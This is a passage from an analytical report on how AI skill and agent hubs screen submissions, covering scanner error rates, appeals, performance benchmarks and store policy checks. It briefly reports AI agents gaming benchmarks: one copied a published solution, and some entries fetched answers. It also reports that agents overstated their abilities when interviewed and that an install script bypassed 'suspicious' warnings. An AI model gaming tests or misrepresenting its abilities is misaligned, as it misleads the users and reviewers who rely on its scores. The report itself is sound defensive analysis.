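If 0.1% of submissions are malicious, reviewers would have to check about 69 flags, which takes 11 hours, for each malicious skill they found. If 12% are malicious, two in three flags would be correct. With these error rates, more than half of the flags are correct only when at least 6.3% of submissions are malicious. If only 0.1% are malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for more than half of the flags to be correct.

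A small hub could manage the workload, since 500 submissions a day at a base rate of 0.1% would take about five hours of review. OpenClaw reports scanning thousands of published versions daily, and at 2,000 a day, review would take 21 hours, or roughly three full-time reviewers. These estimates assume that ten minutes per review is enough. In the scan by Etteib and colleagues, two reviewers disagreed about a third of the flagged skills, so hard cases would probably need more time and more than one person.

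The false positive rate may also be much higher on a live hub than on a benchmark. When run with a language model, SkillSpector wrongly flagged at most 22% of harmless skills in the tests. On ClawHub, however, it advises against 45.8% of everything it has analysed, and malicious skills can account for very little of that. At a false positive rate of 45%, the first row of the table would have about 45,000 flags instead of 6,387.

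VirusTotal shows a similar gap, flagging 0.1% of the popular skills that Guo and colleagues tested but 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because popular skills are probably better made than average and ClawHub's verdicts can be wrong.

One likely reason for the gap is that benchmarks leave out the hard cases. Yang and colleagues, for example, excluded skills they classed as risky or suspicious. A hub receives many of these, and a warning about one may be reasonable even if the skill isn't malicious. A hub can measure its own rate by having people check a random sample of flags. Checking 300 would take about 50 hours. Measuring what the scanner misses is much harder, because at a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 passed skills would probably contain no malicious ones.

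### Blocking on any flag, on agreement, or after review

A hub with several scanners has to decide how many must flag a skill before the hub acts. Suppose two scanners each catch 80% of malicious skills, wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and make independent errors. Blocking a skill when either scanner flags it catches 96% of malicious skills but also blocks 19% of harmless ones. Blocking only when both flag it reduces those figures to 64% and 1%. Requiring both flags looks attractive on a hub with few malicious skills, because it removes most of the false alarms and keeps most of the catches.

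Waiting for a second scanner to confirm an attack would work badly on ClawHub, because the scanners' mistakes are closely tied to what each one examines. An attack visible only to VirusTotal would get through. The next table applies several rules to the May figures from Koc and colleagues. Their published totals set upper limits but don't give exact numbers for every combination.

| Rule | Skills affected | Of the 206 with a malicious verdict | Time to review them all |
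|---|---|---|---|
| Any scanner objects | 35,600 (52.8%) | 156 | 5,930 hours |
| VirusTotal objects | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 | 870 hours |
| At least two object | 6,447 (9.6%) | At most 34 | 1,070 hours |
| All three object | 468 (0.7%) | At most 14 | 78 hours |

Blocking on any flag would remove more than half the hub and miss a quarter of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. Blocking only when two scanners agree would affect more skills than blocking on VirusTotal alone, but would catch less than a quarter as many of the 206. VirusTotal's lead is probably exaggerated, because ClawScan had access to VirusTotal's results when it gave the verdicts, and because known malware is the easiest kind of attack to confirm. The evidence against requiring agreement is stronger, and it matches what Guo and colleagues found when they paired package scanners with prompt injection filters.

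Sending every flag to a person avoids wrongly blocking honest authors, but it takes the hours shown in the last column of the base-rate table. The hub can reduce those hours by adding a second automatic check before human review. The sandbox SkillDetonate caught 87% of real malicious skills in its test and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the scanner's, running it on the 6,387 flags in the table's first row would leave about 207, of which 81 would be malicious. A person could check all 207 in about 35 hours. The real saving would be smaller, since a harmless skill that looks strange to a scanner is also more likely to behave strangely in a sandbox. The sandbox would also miss 12 of the 93 malicious skills that the scanner had caught.

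A hub can also save time by matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence. ClawHub's own rule-based engine raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so a hub could reasonably let it block skills automatically, even though it catches few malicious ones. Weaker evidence would lead only to a warning or a review. The engine might still block some honest skills, because the test result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%, or 500 wrong blocks among 100,000 honest submissions.

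ClawHub follows roughly this pattern but uses a model in place of most reviewers. A person could check all 206 malicious verdicts in about 34 hours, which seems worthwhile because these decisions hurt authors most. Checking the 25,504 suspicious verdicts would take about 4,250 hours, or two years of full-time work.

Such a check would not catch skills that ClawScan cleared or left available. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. After the team reported them, OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them.

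Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers focus on disputed cases, such as skills that only one scanner flagged or clean skills that carry warnings. They propose that reviewers record separate findings for each skill, including its declared purpose, its actual behaviour, the access it needs, where it sends data and whether it hides instructions. The hub would derive the verdict from these records. This would make disagreements easier to resolve, because two reviewers may agree on what a skill does and differ only on whether that is acceptable.

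### What a warning tells the user

Some skills deserve both a strong warning and a clean verdict. Koc and colleagues describe whoop-central, a skill that gives an agent access to the user's health data. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills and 59 for suspicious ones, so no useful cut-off on the score would rate it clean. ClawScan rated it clean because it does what it claims. The high score is also a valid warning, since the skill handles biometric data and access tokens, and users should know this before installing it.

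A skill for controlling Roku television devices is the opposite case. It is a real tool from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it also accepts commands through Telegram and a local connection without clearly disclosing this or controlling who can send them. ClawScan rated it suspicious. A hub that trusted the publisher's reputation would have missed the problem, which is a reason to doubt that official publishers should be allowed to skip the check at installation.

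Both verdicts seem sensible to someone who has read the details, but most users see only a label. The page for a suspicious skill carries a notice that ClawHub "flagged this skill as suspicious", with an instruction to review the scan results first. In May, more than a third of the catalogue had this warning. Individual scanners flag even more skills. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector had at least one finding, of low severity or above, on 91.4% of the skills it had analysed, and AI-Infra-Guard on 55.2%.

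A warning this common should barely change a user's mind. Suppose that 0.3% of skills are malicious and that SkillSpector advises against 94% of them, its best result in the tests. Since it also advises against 45.8% of all skills, its advice raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 3 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000. The absence of that advice would be more informative, lowering the chance to about 3 in 10,000. But this second figure assumes that SkillSpector's recall is as high on the hub as in the tests, and the May snapshot, where it flagged 14 of 206, gives little reason to expect that.

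No one has directly measured how ClawHub's users respond to warnings. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research showing that software engineers routinely ignore or suppress warnings from code-checking tools, and ClawHub's users probably do the same. In a March 2026 audit of one skill, ClawHub noted that the install script was written to continue automatically past "suspicious" warnings.

The newer labels help by separating what a skill can do from the recommended response, but they may not make warnings less common. A skill passes only if the audit finds nothing above low risk, so many useful skills that need an account will show "review" even when nothing is wrong with them. Users would learn more from a specific sentence, such as "this skill can post from your account", than from a label they see often. ClawHub's audit pages include such explanations, along with the relevant part of the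 skill and a recommendation, but users have to open the audit to read them.

### Appeals

Automatic blocks and warnings will sometimes be wrong, so honest authors need a way to challenge them. In February, ClawHub invited authors to send an email. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* page later described a command for requesting a new scan, and an appeal in which the author explains what has changed or why the flag is wrong.

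OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* page now describes a different route for a version that a scanner has marked as malicious. The author downloads the stored scan results, fixes the skill and uploads it under a new version number. People who have lost access to their accounts can appeal through a separate form. Moderators can also hide a listing while they investigate, and lift the hold if they confirm a false positive. The documentation gives no figures for how many authors appeal or how often they succeed.

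Uploading a fixed version works well for an author who made a mistake, but not for one whose skill has nothing to fix. For example, a scanner blocked the phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued the key, which the skill has to do to work. Such cases need a person who can overrule the scanner.

The route can also encourage authors to make their skills harder to check. In *False positive*, iret77, the publisher of a skill called clawsy, objected that ClawHub still rated it suspicious after all its scripts and server code had been removed. iret77 suspected that the flag was left over from the earlier version, and said the new package contained only two documents and no executable code. The complaint may well have been justified, but a skill without code can still be harmful, and most of the harmful features that Liu and colleagues found were in instruction files.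 If a hub cleared skills simply for containing no code, authors would have a reason to move their programs somewhere the hub can't inspect.

Rescanning the same files is not a proper appeal. Scanners that use a language model can change their verdict from one run to the next, so a different result may be chance. A hub could instead run the scan several times and send the skill to a person if the results conflict.

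Mistakes do more harm when they affect a whole account than when they affect one listing. ClawHub checks daily for signs of publisher abuse and automatically warns publishers who reach its threshold for a possible ban. If a publisher is still over the threshold after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without a human decision. OpenClaw keeps its less certain signals out of this process. The warning gives honest publishers some time to object, but those who miss it could lose access to every skill they have published.

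## Testing whether the agent does its job

Security checks do not show whether a submission does its job well. A hub can find out by giving an agent tasks and grading the results. Most published tests of this kind cover skills, and their results may not carry over to whole agents.

A hub can learn little about an agent's performance by reading its files. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) scored 145 skills with about 50 fixed rules for structure, and separately with a language model that judged the clarity of the writing. Most skills passed both checks, but the two scores were barely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Neither method can show whether an agent will find the skill when it is relevant or run the right script.

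### The steps of a performance test

A test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "Reports the columns, the number of missing values and any entries of the wrong type" gives a grader something to check, whereas almost any answer would satisfy "Summarises CSV files".

The hub or the author then writes tasks. NVIDIA's *Eval Datasets* documentation sorts them into four kinds, which for the spreadsheet skill might look like this:

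| Kind | What it tests | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The user names the skill | "Use csv-summary on sales.csv." |
| Implicit | The user describes the task without naming the skill | "What's in sales.csv?" |
| Contextual | The task comes up inside a larger project | "I'm writing the quarterly report. Is the data in sales.csv complete?" |
| Negative | The skill should stay unused | "Rename the first column of sales.csv." |

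Without negative tasks, a skill that loads for every request would get full marks. A whole agent should likewise do nothing in response to some requests, such as when an agent that pays invoices receives one it has already paid.

The tasks also have to cover everything the agent claims to do. *Skill Coverage* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task while using only some of what a skill documents. For example, a file with no missing values would not test whether the spreadsheet skill counts them correctly.

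Next, the hub runs each task twice in fresh sandboxes, once with the skill and once without it, keeping the model, request and input files the same. The sandboxes can be the same ones it uses for security runs. Skill Lift is the agent's score with the skill minus its score without it. If the agent scores 80% both ways, the Skill Lift is zero, although 80% would look respectable on a listing. To test a whole agent, a hub would need a different baseline, such as a general-purpose agent that runs on the same model, because removing the agent leaves nothing to run.

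A program can grade tasks that have an exact answer, such as counting the missing values in a dataset, and it will grade the same answer the same way every time. Open-ended answers usually need to be graded by a person or a language model, and a language model's grades need to be checked against human grades.

Finally, the hub publishes the result with the versions of the skill, the agent program, the model and the tasks, because a change to any of these can change the score. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* recommends rerunning tests after a model update, because a skill that worked last month may behave differently. Users may no longer need the skill if the new model passes the tests without it.

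### NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator

The largest published test of a skill catalogue comes from NVIDIA, which described its open-source tool SkillEvaluator in August 2026. Its first tier checks a skill's files for security problems, leaked secrets, licences and format. The second looks for text that repeats within a skill or overlaps with other skills in the catalogue. The third runs an agent on tasks with and without the skill. Under the rules in NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*, serious findings in the first tier or a failure in the third can block a skill, while findings in the second are only advisory.

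NVIDIA tested more than 300 of its own skills, which cover over 30 of its products. It used two agent programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and scored each run out of 100 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Without the skill | With the skill | Skill Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: is the final answer right? | 46 | 87 | +41 |
| Discoverability: does the skill load when it should, and only then? | 42 | 82 | +40 |
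| Effectiveness: does the agent reach the goal and follow the expected steps? | 39 | 78 | +39 |
| Efficiency: does it avoid wasted steps? | 43 | 78 | +35 |
| Security: does it avoid unsafe actions? | 97 | 98 | +1 |
| Average | | | +31 |

The average was 34 points with Claude Code and 29 with Codex, but it varied much more between products, from about 2 points to 46. Some skills also made the agent more expensive to run. One installation skill more than doubled token use, although a memory-optimisation skill cut it by 77%.

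OpenClaw is piloting SkillEvaluator on ClawHub for official organisations. The hub runs the third tier and shows the scores with and without the skill in an "Evals" tab on the listing. These scores help users judge whether the skill improves results, which stars and download counts don't measure. However, the pilot excludes unknown authors, whose work users have the least other evidence about.

### How much of the 31 points to believe

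Part of the gain comes from the scoring. Discoverability and efficiency partly measure whether the agent finds and uses the skill, which an agent without the skill cannot do. NVIDIA acknowledges this and treats only correctness and effectiveness as fair comparisons, but these may have a milder form of the same problem. NVIDIA's *Tier 3* documentation lists five correctness criteria for tasks where the skill should load, and one is whether the agent identified the skill. If the grader applies that criterion to both runs, it could account for up to 20 of the 41 points. The August results may predate this rule.

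Effectiveness depends partly on a list of expected behaviours for each task. The example list in NVIDIA's documentation includes reading the skill's instruction file, so an agent without the skill would lose marks even if it did the work perfectly.

The tool can also write the tasks itself, using the skill's name, description, instructions and script names. These tasks are a reasonable test of whether the skill does what it describes, but they may not be much like what users ask for. An optional step rewrites the expected answers to match what an agent did in an earlier run. If the agent made a mistake, it could become the expected answer, so someone needs to review the tasks afterwards.

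Language models grade correctness and effectiveness. NVIDIA states that it has not published any comparison of these grades with human ones. Each grader receives only some of the evidence from a run, and on a long run it may mark a step as missing because that part of the record did not fit.

NVIDIA ran each task only once for 85% of the skills and twice for the rest, and it gave no confidence intervals. The results for individual skills are therefore less reliable than the average, which draws on thousands of runs. More runs would not remove the other biases. NVIDIA made the products, the skills and the tool, and the catalogue probably leaves out some of the worst performers because a skill must pass the tool's checks before publication.

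Kevin and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, give a more cautious estimate. They compared 947 pairs of runs, using four agent programs and 58 skills from production use, and found an average Skill Lift of 21 points (95% confidence interval 19.7 to 23.0). The lift was 18 points when they counted only the accuracy of the answer and whether the agent reached the goal. It was positive in 72.8% of pairs, so in more than a quarter the skill made no difference or made things worse. The interval is probably too narrow because it reflects variation between pairs, with about 16 pairs per skill, and a different set of skills could easily give a different average.

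A skill could also pass SkillEvaluator without helping the agent. It passes if at least one agent program scores 50% or more on every dimension with the skill installed, regardless of its Skill Lift, so a skill that teaches an agent something it already does well could pass. An earlier copy of NVIDIA's *Reports & Results* page set the pass mark at 70%, so users should check a verdict's date as well as the two scores behind it.

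### Independent comparisons

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills without relying on vendors to grade their own. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with skills chosen by an expert and a program that checks the result. The researchers ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of model and agent program.

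The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Natural science gained the most (28.8 points), while software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7) gained the least. The paper suggests that models already know more about those two fields from their training.

The agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed a needlessly complicated method, and others replaced an approach that would have worked better. Skills with the most comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for compact and standard ones.

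SkillsBench probably overstates how much a typical listing improves an agent's performance. Its skills came from the top quarter of a much larger pool by quality score, according to *Skill Coverage*, and the benchmark excludes tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. These choices make sense for a test meant to distinguish good skills from bad ones, but they raise the average improvement.

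In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from the skills instead of the tasks and got a very different result. They chose 98 public software engineering skills from a marketplace's rankings, paired each with a real software project, and had a language model write ten tasks for each skill based on its text. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of automated tests passed was 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them.

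| Effect of the skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 4 |
| No significant effect | 92 |
| Significant harm | 2 |

Even the six significant results need caution. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, about five of the 98 skills would look significant by chance even if none had any effect. Two of the six have stronger support. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised the score by 17.7 points because agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 of the 40 without it. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered scores by 16 to 19 points on all four combinations of model and agent program.

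A skill can make an agent perform worse even when its advice is relevant. In one task, the agent had to put four files in a folder specified in the request. It passed all 16 tests without the skill, but when given the skill, it copied a template that used a different folder and failed 14 of them.

The gap between the two studies has several likely causes. The agents in SWE-Skills-Bench already passed three-quarters of the tests without skills, so they had less room to improve. SkillsBench also favoured good skills and tasks where skills mattered. The skills in SWE-Skills-Bench are probably closer to what authors upload to a hub, at least in software engineering, and most of them seem to add little. However, Han and colleagues acknowledge that ten tasks are too few to show that a particular skill has no effect.

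Results also varied with the agent program. With the same model, 40 of the 98 skills helped in Codex and hurt in Claude Code, or the reverse. Some of this is surely noise, but a hub should still name the model and agent program it tested with, and not present the score as a property of the skill alone.

Both studies gave the agent an easier task than it would face on a user's computer. SkillsBench supplied only the skills chosen for each task, and Han and colleagues told the agent which skill to use. A user may have dozens of skills installed, and the agent has to pick the right one. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure this in *SkillBuffBench* by adding a third condition, in which the agent chooses from a library of installed skills. They have published the design and the first four tasks, but no results yet.

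### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent passes 16 of 20 tasks, or 80%. With a different 20 tasks of the same kind, it might pass 14 or 18. If *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Tasks | Pass rate | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | About 17.5 points | 62% to 98% |
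| 100 | 80% | About 8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 80% | About 4 points | 76% to 84% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same 20 tasks shows how much the agent varies from run to run, but it doesn't reduce the margin as much as adding new tasks would, because 20 tasks are still a small sample of what users might ask.

The difference between two scores is even less certain than either score. Suppose the agent passes 12 of 20 tasks without a skill and 16 with it, because the skill fixes five tasks and breaks one. The pass rate rises by 20 points, but if the skill had no real effect, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time. SkillEvaluator treats a rise of 5 points or more as a sign that the skill helps, regardless of the number of tasks, so with 20 tasks one extra pass is enough.

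Some listings base their performance claims on very few test tasks. Tessl runs a skill registry that compares results with and without a skill, on tasks that the skill's author writes or that Tessl's *Evaluate skill quality using scenarios* tools generate. The listing for one of Tessl's own skills advertises an impact of "3.37x", based on two tasks. The ratio makes the result look more precise than it is, and it doesn't show that the score rose from about 27% to 91%.

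Scores are better presented with a margin of error, as on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One agent program ranks sixth there with Claude Opus 4.8 (74.6% ± 2.4 points) and seventh with Gemini 3 Pro (74.4% ± 2.6 points). The 0.2-point gap between these two entries is much smaller than either margin, so their order doesn't show which is better.

Better estimates take more runs. The number of runs is the number of tasks, times the number of agent programs, times the attempts per task, times two (with and without the skill). Four tasks on two agent programs, with one attempt each, take 16 runs. In NVIDIA's two published examples, a pair of runs took between 75 seconds and almost 12 minutes. At those speeds, a hub that received 500 submissions a day would need between 4 and 32 sandboxes running around the clock to do 16 runs per submission, not counting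 set-up and grading. With 400 tasks per submission, it would need 100 times as many.

A hub can't measure every submission well. It could run a few tasks on everything, which would catch skills that fail completely, and save longer tests for listings that are popular or whose authors make specific claims.

### Certifying agents with live usage data

Whole agents need other measures, and the consultancy Accenture has published some for its catalogue of agents and tool servers, called Agent Gallery. Accenture's *Performance Certification* page lists four criteria, each of which an agent passes or fails:

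| Criterion | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses the right tool for the request | Generated tasks |
| It calls the tool with the right format and inputs | Generated tasks |
| Tool calls finish without recurring errors | Logs from live use |
| It responds quickly enough | Live use, or test runs if there is no live data |

To test whether an agent calls the right tool with the right inputs, Accenture generates tasks from the agent's published description and works out the expected tool and inputs by analysing its code. This takes little effort to repeat across many agents. But it assumes the tool descriptions are correct, so an agent whose search tool returns bad results could still pass by calling that tool properly.

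The format check probably does little to tell agents apart. In Accenture's own research, strong models scored above 98% on naming real tools and following their formats, and differed more in planning and in combining several tools. None of the four criteria measures whether the user got a correct answer, which SkillEvaluator and SkillsBench try to measure first.

Accenture uses live data to measure errors because many agents need passwords or paid accounts that an automated test doesn't have. Live data also reflects what users really ask for. The main drawback is that a new agent has no live data, so the hub has to let people use an agent before it can finish certifying it. Small samples are also a problem, because an agent whose first 20 tool calls all succeed could still have a true error rate as high as about 14%. Error logs also miss calls that succeed but return the wrong information.

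Accenture can estimate an agent's speed in test runs, without waiting for usage data. Agents may take at most a minute to start and must average under 30 seconds. The page gives no equivalent for error rates, so an agent that few people use might go a long time without reliable evidence of how often it fails.

### Interviewing candidate agents

A registry could also ask agents what they can do. Pautsch and colleagues tried this for AgentHub, their proposed registry, using four pairs of agents with overlapping abilities. They wrote 24 requests that several agents could plausibly handle, each with one intended best match. In one version of the test, the system ranked the agents by a text search over their descriptions. In the other, it also interviewed the top candidates before recommending one.

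| | Search only | Search and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent came first | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Right agent in the top three | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Time per request | 0.57 seconds | 101 seconds |

The first-choice score fell from 83.3% to 73.6% with interviews, and the process took almost 180 times as long. The test covered only 24 requests, so the drop amounts to two or three requests, and the gain in the top three is less than one request on average. This does not establish that interviews do harm, but they showed no benefit large enough to justify the wait.

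Pautsch and colleagues noticed that some agents misrepresented their abilities, which may explain part of the drop. Choosing agents by interview rewards those that overstate what they can do, and the answers come from a model that may lack accurate information about the agent's abilities. The researchers present the interviews mainly as a way to produce evidence. A hub would get better evidence by giving the agent a small piece of the user's task and grading the result.

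### How authors and agents game a benchmark

When scores affect which agents people install, developers have a reason to raise their scores without improving their agents. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* describes several cases on its public leaderboard. The team removed or rescored entries in which the agent came with the answers or fetched them from the internet, and it found one entry that had changed the time limits. At least two of the developers said they had not meant to cheat.

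An agent can also exploit a test without its author's help. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to add a feature to a real software project. The project had already published the solution, which the agent found and copied. The task was meant to test whether the agent could write the feature itself, but the score measured its ability to find the published solution.

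Terminal-Bench now scores a run as zero if the agent found a loophole, and removes the whole entry if the developer tampered with the test. Developers must submit a full record of every run that passed, and a language model checks these records for shortcuts. Developers can dispute its findings.

Tests of skills are simpler to game, because the author often writes both the skill and the tasks. SkillEvaluator keeps the task files out of the agent's reach during a run, but an author can still put the answers in the skill itself. SkillsBench rejects skills that contain file names, numbers or expected results from a particular task, and requires skills to help with a whole class of problems. A hub could run a similar check automatically.

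Hidden tasks are a stronger defence, because an agent's author cannot prepare answers to tasks they have never seen. SkillBuffBench keeps its reference solutions and grading programs from the agent, and its sandbox can reach only the model and the outside services that a task declares. If a run tries to reach a blocked source, the researchers flag it and discard the result.

When test tasks are hidden, outsiders can't check whether they are fair, and an honest author who gets a low score can't see what went wrong. If the agent runs as a remote service, its publisher still receives every task as a request and can prepare for the next test. A hub could publish a few sample tasks, keep the rest private and replace the private ones regularly, especially for remote services.

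### Evidence that others can rerun

Publishing enough detail for others to repeat a test also makes cheating riskier. Pautsch and colleagues propose evidence records for this purpose. Each record covers one version of an agent, identified by a digital fingerprint of its manifest. It contains the test's method, settings, inputs and outputs, with fingerprints that reveal any later change. Other parties can add signed statements, for instance that they reran the test and got a similar result. AgentHub is still a prototype, and Pautsch and colleagues have not yet measured how often a rerun reproduces the original score.

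For the spreadsheet skill, a record for version 1.0.0 might include the 20 test files, the grading program, the names and versions of the model and agent program, and the agent's answer to each task. A user who works mainly with dates could look at the tasks that involved dates and ignore the overall score. If the author released version 1.1.0, the old record would stay with version 1.0.0 and the new version would need its own test.

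Dong and colleagues plan to publish similar fingerprints of the task inputs, tools and grading rules with every result. This would let readers confirm that two scores came from the same test, even when some tasks are private.

A rerun will rarely give exactly the same score, because agents vary between runs. If the recorded score is 80% on 20 tasks and a rerun gives 65%, the difference is three tasks, which is weak evidence of cheating. The same drop on 400 tasks would be a difference of 60 tasks, which would give the hub good reason to ask the author for an explanation.

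## Checking platform rules and the law

An agent can be free of malware and good at its job but still break a rule. A hub that checks for this has to determine separately whether the agent obeys the hub's own rules, the usage policy of the company whose model it runs on, and the law where people will use it.

Passing one of these checks doesn't mean passing the others. For example, Microsoft requires any Teams app or agent that infers emotions from people's faces to say so prominently in its listing. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in Germany could therefore break the law by using a correctly labelled agent.

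A hub has the most control over its own rules. A skill usually runs on the model the user has chosen, in the user's country, so the hub often can't know which usage policy or law applies. It can ban some uses. For the rest, it can ask authors to declare what their submission is for and tell users what conditions apply.

### What four stores require

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce all publish entry rules for their stores.

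| Store | Some of the rules | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Directory (OpenAI) | Verified publisher; detailed privacy policy; no collecting of passwords, health records or government ID numbers | Automated scans, then a review team |
| Anthropic's directories | Accurate descriptions; no hidden instructions; no money transfers or advertising | For tool servers, an automatic scan; reviewers also test selected listings |
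| Microsoft's marketplace | Privacy policy; publisher's own attestation; a check for harmful content | Automated checks within Microsoft's validation process |
| AgentExchange (Salesforce) | A security review before customers can install | Salesforce's Product Security team |

Listings in the ChatGPT Directory are plugins, which contain skills, a connection to a tool server, or both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a privacy policy that states what personal data the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. Plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or other digital products, and they may not transfer money or make investment trades. The guidelines also ban a long list of goods and services, including weapons and debt relief.

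According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a plugin's author first uploads the package and fixes any errors that block submission, but can leave other automated findings for the review team to consider. If the plugin connects to a tool server, the author also supplies a test account, a video, five cases in which the plugin should act, and three in which it should not. Authors must attest that they comply with OpenAI's policies, and they can appeal a rejection by replying to the rejection email.

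Anthropic reviews most tool servers less closely. It scans each one automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. It may then choose listings that seem especially useful and give them a "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. Anthropic says even this review "isn't a security audit". The label affects how prominently a listing appears, but once a user connects a tool, it gets the same access to their data under either label.

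Some of Anthropic's rules support safeguards that apply when a tool runs. Anthropic rejects any tool that uses a single general-purpose function to both read and change data. Its Claude models can run read-only tools without asking each time, but always ask before running a tool that its developer has marked as destructive. A combined tool would defeat this safeguard. Anthropic's directory terms also let it refuse or remove a listing at any time and for any reason, so following every rule does not guarantee a listing.

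Microsoft puts public agents through its marketplace's validation process and handles agents that a company builds for its own staff separately. Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* describes a route for these internal agents, introduced in May 2026, in which an employee submits an agent and the company's administrators decide whether to publish it. Administrators are better placed than a public store to answer the legal question, because they know what the agent is for and where their colleagues will use it.

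Salesforce's review is the slowest of the four. *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* estimates one to two weeks to check a submission for completeness and three to four weeks for the first test. A failed submission needs another two to three weeks of testing, plus time to fix the problems. Authors pay a fee unless their product is free. Salesforce describes the review as "black-box, time-limited" and warns that its findings are only examples of what needs fixing. Reviewers look for security vulnerabilities, so an agent could pass and still be unlawful for some customers to use.

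None of these documents reports how many submissions the stores reject or how many rule-breaking listings get through. The best evidence comes from studies of an earlier kind of listing, OpenAI's custom GPTs.

### How well custom GPTs followed the rules

Many custom GPTs could send data to outside services through connections called Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. The researchers used language models to identify what data each Action collected and then compare this with the Action's privacy policy.

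Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited. A language model made these judgments, so some individual results are probably wrong, but the disclosure rate is so low that moderate errors would not change the overall conclusion. A missing disclosure doesn't show that anyone misused the data.

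Another study, *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), checked whether the privacy policies existed at all. Of the 109 web domains it examined that GPTs sent data to, 92 (84%) had a reachable policy. Five of the other links led only to a company's homepage, and one was a placeholder. OpenAI required the link but did not review the page it led to. The two studies used different samples and units, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a hub that only tests whether the link works will pass most authors, including many whose policies leave out data they collect.

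The evidence on banned uses is weaker. The 0.3% violation rate for custom GPTs mentioned earlier counts only violations that researchers found, so the true rate may be higher. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that searching for the single word "girlfriend" brought up multiple companion chatbots, although OpenAI had banned GPTs for romantic relationships. It doesn't estimate how common they were.

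Violation rates also depend on how much a store prohibits. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) reports that the stores Coze and Cici had no usage guidelines for developers that year. A store like that could report very few violations because it had few rules to break.

OpenAI's process has changed since most of these studies. In December 2025, the company announced that developers could submit apps for review before publication (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The current rules specify what a privacy policy must contain and require publishers to verify their identity. The ban on collecting passwords already existed in 2024, when some Actions collected them anyway. Any improvement would therefore have to come mainly from the review, and the older studies can't show how well that works.

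### What a program can check

Many rules have a part that a program can test and a part that depends on judgment.

| Subject | What a program can check | What a person may need to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Does the package include a licence the hub accepts? | Did the author have the right to publish this material? |
| Personal data | Do the inputs ask for passwords, ID numbers or health details? | Does the task really need the data? |
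| Privacy policy | Does the link work, and does the page cover the required topics? | Does the policy match what the agent does? |
| Banned uses | Does the text describe a prohibited product or activity? | Is a borderline use acceptable? |
| Publisher | Has the publisher verified their identity? | Would the agent's name mislead people about who made it? |

Microsoft's Responsible AI check automatically screens an agent's name, description and instructions for banned uses, and the author can't publish until the agent passes. Microsoft's example is CityRanker, a travel assistant whose instructions tell it to make users hate low-ranked cities and to suggest that they support extremist groups. The check rejects it for encouraging harmful actions. This case is easy because the author wrote the harmful purpose into the instructions. An agent with a bland description and a harmful use would be much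 harder to catch.

Rules that ban specific words can also block harmless agents. Microsoft's marketplace policies prohibit instructional phrases such as "ignore", "delete" and "reset" in an agent's manifest. Such a rule is easy to automate and may stop some prompt injections, but applied literally, it would reject a spreadsheet agent whose instructions say to ignore blank rows. Security scanners have the same problem when they flag ordinary instructions as attacks.

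A language model can also compare a system's documentation with the law. *PASTA* (2026) presents a tool that does this for several laws and bills at once, including the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR) and Colorado's AI act. The researchers tested it in a study with 12 practitioners and a separate evaluation by legal experts, and they report that its results were "directionally consistent" with the experts' reasoning. This modest claim suggests that the tool is more useful for spotting issues than for settling them. The tool also covers AIDA, a Canadian bill that lapsed in 2025, so a hub would have to keep the list of laws up to date.

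The tool reads documentation, so it has the same main weakness as checking privacy links. If an author doesn't mention that an agent stores users' files, the assessment will probably miss it. A hub could check the documentation against the sandbox record, but that can't show what the company that receives the data does with it.

### The browser skill that ClawHub refused

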